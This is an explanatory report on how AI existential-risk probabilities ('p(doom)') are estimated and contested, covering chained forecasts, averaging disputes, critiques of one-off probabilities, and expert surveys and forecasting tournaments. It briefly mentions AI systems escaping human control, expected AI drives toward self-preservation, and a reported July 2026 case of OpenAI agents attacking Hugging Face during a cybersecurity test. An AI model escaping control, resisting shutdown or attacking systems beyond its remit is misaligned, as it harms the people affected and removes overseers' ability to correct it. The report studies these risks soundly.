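*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) came a year after the same blogger worked through eleven claims drawn up by Liron Shapira, on the principle that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one of them. The blogger gave a 15 per cent chance to AGI not arriving by 2040, 30 per cent to intelligence bringing moral goodness, and 20 per cent to humans catching and stopping a misaligned AGI. Combined with his answers to the other claims, these gave a 30.63 per cent chance of doom by 2040.

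He then discounted the result, 0.3063, three times. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed, by 0.2 because people with good forecasting records thought extinction very unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials were not behaving as if they expected to die. The final figure was 2.76 per cent.

He called the three discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds on a claim, not its probability. A probability of 30.63 per cent is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the three factors gives about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8 per cent. The error is larger when the starting probability is higher. A commenter noticed that the three factors multiply to 0.09, so his method could never have produced a p(doom) above 9 per cent, even if the eleven claims had made doom certain.

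Before working out his p(doom), one blogger believed it was between 1 and 5 per cent. His result fell in the middle of that range, which he admitted is a warning sign of confirmation bias, though he said he had started with an open mind. Giving such a figure to two decimal places can make it look less dependent on gut feeling than it is.

### What a long chain leaves out

To estimate the probability of the fifth step in a chain, a forecaster has to assume that the first four have happened. In Carlsmith's chain, that means alignment proved hard, companies used the systems anyway and some of the systems began to seek power. People in that world have ignored or missed several warnings, so they are probably worse at containing AI than people today would expect to be. Forecasters who treat the steps as independent usually get a product that is too low. If two steps each look 50 per cent likely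 today, but the second would be 90 per cent likely once the first had happened, multiplying the two original figures gives 25 per cent, but the chance of both happening is 45 per cent.

The same event can also make the first step toward extinction more likely and a later step less likely. Bates gives the example of researchers reaching AGI by copying a human brain in software, which might make AGI both more likely to arrive and easier to align.

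The result also depends on how many steps the story is divided into. Five steps of 80 per cent multiply to 33 per cent, and ten multiply to 11 per cent. Dividing a step shouldn't change the total, since the smaller steps ought to have higher probabilities, but people tend to avoid very high figures. One critic of Bates's survey suspected that some respondents had answered close to 50 per cent because anything else felt overconfident. Six answers of 50 per cent multiply to less than 2 per cent.

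A chain also follows only one route to catastrophe and counts every other outcome as safe. The third step in Bates's table is 62.5 per cent, and the other 37.5 per cent of the probability that reaches it covers cases in which somebody tells an AGI to do something catastrophic. Bates excluded these cases because he was answering a question about AI that escapes control, so his total is only part of a p(doom). He also assumed that only one AGI would ever exist. If people build ten, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent.

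Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and others think that many different failures could lead to disaster and that humanity has to avoid all of them. Some philosophers similarly list the ways people could survive: science hits a barrier, governments ban the research, the AI systems have harmless goals, or people can reliably detect and switch off the dangerous ones. Doom then requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 66 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but someone who is unsure and leans towards pessimism will find it easier to write 90 per cent when asked how likely a way of surviving is to fail.

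A list of routes to disaster can instead make the estimate too high, as the critic of Bates's survey accepted. This happens if the list counts overlapping routes as separate or leaves out ways people could block them. Bates's survey gives a rough check on how much the format matters, because he also asked people for the overall probability directly. All respondents together gave 23.2 per cent when asked directly, against 18.7 per cent from the steps. For the experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent. The estimate from the steps was lower both times, as the objection predicts, but only by a fifth to a quarter. The same people answered both kinds of question and may have made their answers agree, so the true effect could be larger.

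### The dispute over averaging

Bates's headline figure was 1.6 per cent rather than 18.7 per cent, although both came from the same 42 people. He was entering a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had put the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 15 per cent and offered prizes to anyone who could persuade it to change that estimate.

Bates thought that multiplying averages hides how uncertain people are about each step, so he borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A computer picks one person's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second and so on, then multiplies the six. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. One low answer is enough to make the product small: four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 multiply to 1.3 per cent. A high answer can't make up for it, because multiplying by even 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. About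 half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or more.

Bates combined these into one figure using a geometric mean. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 1 and 100 it is 10, while the arithmetic mean, half their sum, is 50.5. Very small values greatly lower a geometric mean.

A smaller example shows what depends on the choice. Suppose disaster requires three independent steps, and for each step the true probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. There are eight possible combinations, all equally likely:

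| Steps with a probability of 90% | Number of combinations | Probability of disaster in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean of the eight probabilities is 12.5 per cent, and the geometric mean is 2.7.

The probability of disaster is 12.5 per cent. Suppose there were 8,000 planets, a thousand for each combination of likely and unlikely steps. Disaster would strike 729 of the planets where all three steps are likely, 243 of those where two are, 27 of those where one is, and 1 of those where none is, for a total of 1,000. The general rule is to multiply the probability of disaster in each situation by the probability of being in that situation, then add the results. When the situations are equally likely, this gives the arithmetic mean of the probabilities of disaster. Someone who took the probability to be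 2.7 per cent would offer odds of about 36 to 1 against disaster and have to pay out on one planet in eight.

Bates's own results contradict the headline figure of 1.6 per cent if it is read as a probability. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk is at least 50 per cent, that alone adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum put the arithmetic mean of the simulations at 9.65 per cent, about six times the headline figure.

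The same critic gave the example of tossing a fair coin to choose between two others, one that lands heads 99 per cent of the time and one that does so 1 per cent of the time. The chance of heads is 50 per cent, but the geometric mean is just under 10. It is also just under 10 for tails, so the two probabilities add up to about 20 per cent when they should add up to 100. Bates replied that he had taken the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back into a probability. That gives the right answer for the coins because they are symmetrical, but it doesn't in general. For the eight combinations in the table, it gives 3.2 per cent, still far below 12.5.

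There are good arguments for averaging odds in this way to combine several people's forecasts of one event, and Bates did start from a survey. But as another commenter realised, the averages in his table of steps already combine people's answers by that method, and they multiply to 18.7 per cent. Bates got 1.6 per cent by first mixing different people's answers into thousands of chains and then averaging the products. The same 42 sets of answers can therefore give 1.6, 9.65 or 18.7 per cent, depending on how they are combined.

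Bates considered the choice of average a side issue. He mainly wanted people to look at the whole spread of results and plan separately for a world where the risk is low and one where it is high. He compared this to buying a house in an area where houses have a 10 per cent chance of catching fire each year. The buyer then learns that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50 per cent chance and all the others 1 per cent. The buyer should find out who wired the house, because the owner of a 1 per cent house needs to do almost nothing, while the owner of a 50 per cent house should rewire it or sell.

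That is good advice when the two kinds of house exist. It is less clear that Bates's low-risk and high-risk worlds do, because the spread in his simulations comes from disagreement among survey respondents. They may disagree partly about facts that are already settled but unknown, such as how hard alignment is, and partly about choices that people have yet to make, which a funder could hope to influence.

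The method Bates borrowed was also designed for a different purpose. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used it in 2018 to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations when the galaxy should apparently be full of them. If a coin toss decides whether the universe has ten billion civilizations or none, the average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. You can learn little about the chance of finding any civilizations from that average, whereas the average Bates calculated is itself the chance people want to know.

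He acknowledged that the method works badly when the steps are connected, and such a connection can affect the result even more than the choice of average. In the three-step example, suppose a single hidden fact determines whether every step has a probability of 90 per cent or every step has a probability of 10 per cent. If the two cases are equally likely, the average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the chance of disaster is the average of 72.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent, or 36.5 per cent.

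### Moving towards other people's numbers

By 2026 the blogger with the eleven claims had decided that his discounts were "completely wrong". He now thought that experts who warn about their own field were a better comparison than religious prophets, and that he had been naive to take officials' silence as reassurance. His figure from the claims alone had risen to 42.22 per cent. He kept only the allowance for superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and changed how he made it.

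He now took a weighted average, giving 60 per cent of the weight to the superforecasters' figure of 0.88 per cent and 40 per cent to his own figure of 42.22 per cent. The result was 17.42 per cent. Under the old discounts, the new figure from the claims would have been below 4 per cent, so nearly all of the rise comes from the change of method, as he says himself.

He called the 60 per cent weight largely arbitrary, and noted that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given about 5 per cent. The two figures he combined also refer to different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, whereas his original calculation estimated the chance of doom by 2040. Extinction is less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, so someone who defers to the superforecasters on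 extinction should use a number lower than their estimate.

There is no agreed formula for adjusting an estimate toward other people's. A person has to decide how much better informed the others are and whether they have weighed the same evidence. It is reasonable to take expert disagreement seriously, but a figure that gives 60 per cent of the weight to the superforecasters' number depends heavily on how well-founded that number is.

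### Past cases and tested theories

All of these methods require someone to judge the likelihood of events that have never happened. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such judgements have no adequate basis. They compared the p(doom) debate to two people announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone who heard this would ask for the evidence before paying attention to the number.

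According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can support a probability with past cases or with a theory. An insurer uses past cases when it estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Statisticians call those drivers a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. The choice is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but that a forecaster could still compare it with other countries leaving treaties or being forced to change currency.

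To estimate the probability of extinction by AI, people have looked at the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is what forecasters most need to know. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but argue that AI extinction is far too unusual for past cases to help.

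The 2026 blog post shows how much an estimate depends on which past cases AI warnings are compared with. If they are compared with all past predictions that the world was about to end, every earlier case was a false alarm. The blogger now compares them with cases where leading experts said their own field might cause human extinction, and the only other example he can find is nuclear weapons. A single case without extinction is very little evidence, especially since people could only observe it because they survived.

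A theory can sometimes replace past cases, as it does for asteroids. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to larger, rarer impacts. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. Together these give the probability of an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe.

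Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of an asteroid impact can be calculated only because an impact is a purely physical process. The danger from AI depends on inventions that nobody has made and on how governments and companies respond to them. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power AGI needs by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

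A reader who commented on their essay added that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, then estimate how much a defence would help. AI risk has no such baseline, for the reason Paul Christiano gave when he doubted that a world with "no effort" to prevent takeover makes sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that without past cases or a tested theory, a probability is a guess, and calling it subjective just spares the forecaster from explaining it. Their criticism also applies to Carlsmith's chain. Its conclusion follows from the six numbers, as it would in a theory, but somebody still has to supply the numbers. A chain helps if the steps are easier to judge than the whole. That seems true of the incentives to build AI, for which there is plenty of commercial history, and much less true of whether people could contain an AI far more capable than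 they are. Forecasters should also allow for the chance that the whole chain is mistaken, which can't be calculated from within the chain.

Economists also distinguish between risk and uncertainty, following Frank Knight's work in 1921. Risk is measurable, as when someone draws from an urn known to hold ten red balls and ninety white ones, while uncertainty is like drawing from an urn whose contents nobody knows. In September 2026, a political scientist applied this distinction to p(doom) and concluded that existential threats are uncertainties, which a percentage makes look like risks. He didn't object to people stating a percentage as long as everyone understands that it measures confidence.

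### The defence of one-off probabilities

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many rationalist readers, wrote *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) in reply to people who think that probabilities apply only to repeatable events. He begins by arguing that a percentage is clearer than a phrase such as "very unlikely". He thinks this holds even for a space expert who has no formal model and judges the chance of reaching Mars by 2050 only from having noticed many obstacles.

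Alexander rejects the complaint that a number suggests more knowledge than the speaker has, arguing that a probability was never supposed to measure knowledge. The chance of heads is 50 per cent both for a fair coin and for a coin that someone knows is biased without knowing which way. Likewise, a philosopher who has spent a lifetime on whether God exists and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say they are unsure, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into either answer can ask.

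He is right that the two coins call for the same bet on a single toss, but the results should change later bets only on the biased one. Suppose the biased coin lands on one side 90 per cent of the time, we don't know which side, and both coins come up heads three times in a row. The chance of heads on the fourth toss is still 50 per cent for the fair coin but has risen to about 90 per cent for the biased one. Similarly, a listener who hears only a p(doom) of 20 per cent can't tell whether a year of news should move it by one point or by fifty.

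Alexander accepts that people should hold their estimates about AI more loosely than estimates about Mars. He says that someone with no knowledge at all should answer 50 per cent, and that this seems absurd only because everyone knows something. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, so the estimate should start low, but rise because AI is more likely to do so than a trivial invention. Anyone who weighs such considerations ends up with some estimate, and Alexander thinks it clearer to state it as a number. His own estimate is a 20 per cent chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100.

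The weakest part of Scott Alexander's case is the part about total ignorance. Someone who knows nothing could divide the future into extinction and survival and give each 50 per cent, or divide it into extinction, survival under human control and survival under AI control and give extinction a third. Total ignorance gives no reason to prefer either division. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), the hosts of the podcast *Increments* dispute all five of his arguments, including what he says about 50 per cent, though they say they are not defending the view that probabilities are only frequencies. Alexander's case doesn't depend on the point about total ignorance, since nobody who gives a p(doom) is totally ignorant.

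Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that a unique event can, in principle, be given a probability. They object to the quality of these particular estimates and to governments relying on them. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI. They also said they were not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. But they judged current estimates of extinction to be no more rigorous than those of 2024, and wanted people who hear these estimates to know that they don't come from a validated method.

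A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answered the 2024 version of the objection that AI-caused extinction lacks a good reference class. She pointed out that nuclear war lacks one too, since countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet analysts still learn something by asking how a particular move would change the odds. Such estimates let people say in advance what would change their minds.

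In one hypothetical example, one person puts the probability of AI-caused human extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, is shocked and raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second, who had given the attack an 80 per cent chance, raises theirs only to 10.2 per cent.

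The first person's revision breaks the rules of probability. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening, learning that it has happened can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 100, so one in a million can rise to at most one in ten thousand. A reader can catch the mistake only because the example uses numbers, which supports her case. The mistake also suggests that people who exchange these figures rarely check that they are consistent.

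Her second argument was that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. A commenter under their essay asked how they could know this if the evidence is as thin as they claim. If a high estimate needs a basis in past cases or theory, so does a confident low one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. That is an argument about policy and gives no reason to think the probability is low.

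Both sides accept that a p(doom) is a judgement, but they disagree about how far a listener should trust it. Alexander compares citing Bengio's 20 per cent to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because both show the listener that informed people have found the arguments convincing, even though neither is itself an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that climatologists have tested their models against decades of temperature records, and that Bengio has nothing comparable for extinction. His knowledge of AI makes him a better judge of some steps, such as how quickly the systems will improve, but it is much less clear that it helps him judge whether people could stop them.

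## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Any one expert's p(doom) may be unusual, so researchers have also asked large groups for their estimates. Surveys show how widely opinion varies within a profession. Forecasting tournaments have participants debate people who disagree with them, which shows whether the arguments change anyone's estimate.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and paid those who took part. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 per cent.

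Nearly all of these people gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came in three versions, and each respondent saw one of them at random:

| Version of the question (2023) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
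| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so the second version can't be more probable than the first, yet its median and mean were higher. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have produced three groups with nearly the same beliefs. The most likely explanation is that the words "inability to control" brought a specific scenario to mind, and people tend to find an event more probable once they can picture how it would happen. If a change of wording can move the median from 5% to 10%, the survey can't measure researchers' beliefs to within a few percentage points.

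All three versions cover more than extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists this as a weakness because people shorten the results to "risk of extinction". Some respondents described other disasters when explaining their answers, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small share of the probability they gave.

The current figures come from a round AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent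 of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, and it invited authors from the same six venues in both rounds, so answers to the general version can be compared. The median doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose by only about two points. People favour round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5 or 10, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In the combined results for 2024, the median would have been below 10 per cent if a couple of dozen more of the 1,489 answers had been below 10. Researchers probably did become more worried between the two rounds, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests.

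The figures are also nearly two years old, so they predate July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and the debate about AI risk then intensified, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.

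*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the researchers' 2023 answers, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with those of 241 language models. The 10% in the title matches the researchers' latest median. Language models learn from human writing, including articles about such surveys, so their agreement with the researchers is weak evidence about the risk.

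### What a median means when answers differ so much

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is the average. If nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 67 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, the same figures as for the general version in 2023. The three highest answers make up 127 of the 146 points in the sum. If the highest answer were 95 instead of 67, the mean would rise to 19.3, but the median would still be 5.

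The mean answer in 2023 was 16 per cent, but at least half of respondents put the risk at 5 per cent or less. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean, so it would be misleading to write that the average AI researcher put the risk at 16 per cent.

Neither the median nor the mean reveals much about the people at the low end. If the four least worried researchers in the example had all answered one in a billion, the median would still be 5 per cent and the mean would fall only to 15.8 per cent. Answers of 1 per cent and one in a billion have almost the same effect on the published result, even though someone who believes the first has a reason to spend money on reducing the risk and someone who believes the second can ignore it.

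The median describes a typical respondent better than the mean does. The mean is arguably the better single probability for someone who doesn't know which respondent to trust, for the reason given earlier about Bates's simulations. But it gives an answer typed in after a few seconds the same weight as one that took years of thought. The geometric mean is unusable here because a single answer of 0 makes it 0, whatever the other answers are.

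In figures the political writer Richard Hanania gives for December 2024, a quarter of respondents answered 1 per cent or less, half answered 10 per cent or less, and three quarters answered 25 per cent or less. He also reproduces a 2022 chart in which experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Their answers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many fell between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 10 and 100. Hanania thinks non-experts can usually rely on a consensus among experts, but he has little use for these numbers because he sees no agreement in the field.

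The experts disagree greatly about the size of the risk, but about three quarters of the researchers who answered in 2024 put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 1 per cent or more, which is high for an event of that kind. Grace thinks her surveys refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, though she doesn't regard the answers as reliable forecasts.

A respondent who gives a high probability of doom can still be optimistic about AI overall. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

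A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about a harm that seems almost certain. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

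### The researchers who did not answer

About 85 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023, and about 90 per cent of those invited in 2024, didn't take part. If their opinions differ from those of the researchers who did, the results suffer from non-response bias. A reader raised this in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results. The reader wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently.

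Non-response could have a large effect on the results. In the 2024 round, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If the 90 per cent of invitees who did not respond were half as likely to give such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be 0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 25.5, or about 28 per cent, and the true median would be well below 10 per cent.

Grace thinks a bias of that size is implausible. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people who thought the risk was nonsense had no obvious reason to stay away. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions answered none, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one reached the end.

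She also checked whether enthusiasts had raised the result. Respondents said how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3 per cent chose the highest option, which described the topic as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents.

This is good evidence that people already committed to AI safety don't account for the 5 per cent median. It is weaker evidence about researchers who consider all such speculation a waste of time, because they could have deleted an invitation about "the future of AI progress" without knowing that extinction would come up. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have, including drawing attention away from present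 problems and towards long-term risks. Twelve replies from thousands of people are too few to show how common that attitude is.

Some of the known biases work in the other direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average, and those who responded gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond, and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many people optimistic about what AI can achieve. That bias could push the answers either way, since someone who expects powerful AI soon may also expect its dangers soon.

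A response rate of 10 or 15 per cent is normal for a survey of this size, though it doesn't guarantee a representative sample. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26 per cent overall, and about 10 per cent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give very different answers from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers an audience at Harvard University gave before such an event with those the researchers gave in 2023. The audience's mean was 50.5 per cent and its median was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, while the researchers' mean was 16.2 per cent and their median was 5 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the organisers changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later.

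People can also answer a survey without believing that the risk can be estimated. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought it low. Some said that far too little is known to make any estimate. In the AI Impacts surveys, nearly everyone who saw the extinction question gave a number, but some of them might have preferred to say that too little is known.

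### Percentages, odds and dates

Other questions in the same surveys show how much the answers depend on framing. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, it reached 50 per cent in 2116. The dates were 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years.

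Grace and colleagues also asked about tasks in two ways. Half of the respondents saw a list of future years and gave a probability for each, and their answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away. The other half saw a list of probabilities and gave a year for each, which put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight both equally. If AI researchers are this inconsistent about progress in their own field, there is little reason to expect them to be more consistent about extinction, which also depends on politics, war and human behaviour.

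Asking for percentages may encourage high answers. Someone answering in whole percentages can only put a very small risk at 0 or 1 per cent. In a 2023 experiment, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues gave a group of respondents the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those people gave as percentages.

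As AI Impacts describes it, the experiment changed two things at once. The "1 in X" format may have made it easier to express a tiny risk, or the lightning example may have made tiny numbers seem appropriate. Grace knows of no other study that has found the effect, and doubts that it explains her results. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and rounded to a whole percentage would answer 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than other researchers' figures, although they have had more time to compare extinction with other rare events.

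Her argument about rounding is convincing for people who already have a number in mind, but not for people who make one up when asked. To those people, 5 per cent may just mean "unlikely but possible", and they could answer 1 in 20 million to a different question without having changed their minds, because they had no definite belief to begin with. Nobody can tell how many AI researchers are in that position until someone repeats the experiment with them and tests the format separately from the examples.

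Some expert surveys define catastrophe to include events far smaller than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts, collected over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if AI development carried on as usual, 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples given of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so an expert could give these answers and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

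### Tools or agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind these disagreements (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers.

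Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for a probability, and found that their answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

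These are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone might think that a 2 per cent risk is worth working on and that people who say 50 per cent are exaggerating.

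Field also asked whether respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to many arguments for a high p(doom) because it suggests that an AI could resist human control without being designed to. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

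Respondents who knew the research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

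His data only modestly support that explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The safety researchers knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study. Ten such people can produce much of a correlation in a sample of 111. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The larger AI Impacts survey found the same median among people who had hardly thought about the subject as among all respondents, which is evidence against the idea that ignorance keeps estimates low.

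Field tested the effect of new information by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. In one, the AI researcher Stuart Russell explained why AI might be hard to control. Another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading may not be enough to change a considered opinion.

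### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers to humanity, 32 of whom specialised in AI. Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

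Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that in mixed teams, where each group could question the other. Finally, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

The organisers could pay people for accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years. A prize for a forecast of extinction by 2100 would be as useless as a bet on it, so they also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded them for getting close. They offered prizes for persuasive written arguments as well. Rewarding participants for predicting other people's answers encourages them to understand what both sides believe, which is useful in a debate, but it doesn't directly reward them for being right about extinction.

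By the end of the tournament, the median forecasts for AI were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups thought the death of a tenth of humanity several times as likely as extinction. Neither row includes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. That may be one reason the AI experts' 3 per cent is lower than the medians of 5 and 10 per cent in the AI Impacts surveys, which do count permanent disempowerment. The AI experts were also a small group of volunteers, whereas AI Impacts tries to reach every author at its chosen venues.

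After four months of argument, neither group had moved much towards the other. Karger and colleagues found this puzzling, because people who respect one another's judgement should move closer together when they learn that they disagree. A superforecaster who thought the AI experts were equally likely to be right, and averaged the two groups' medians, would have estimated about 1.7 per cent.

People who don't change their estimates after hearing the other side must think its opinion is weak evidence. A superforecaster might reason that people who choose to study a danger probably already feared it. An AI expert might reason that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't carry over to a technology with no precedent, and both groups did underestimate how quickly AI would improve. The tournament couldn't show which group was right about extinction. But its participants spent far longer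 with the opposing arguments than Field's respondents did with a short text, so lack of exposure can't be the main reason they disagreed.

### The search for a crux

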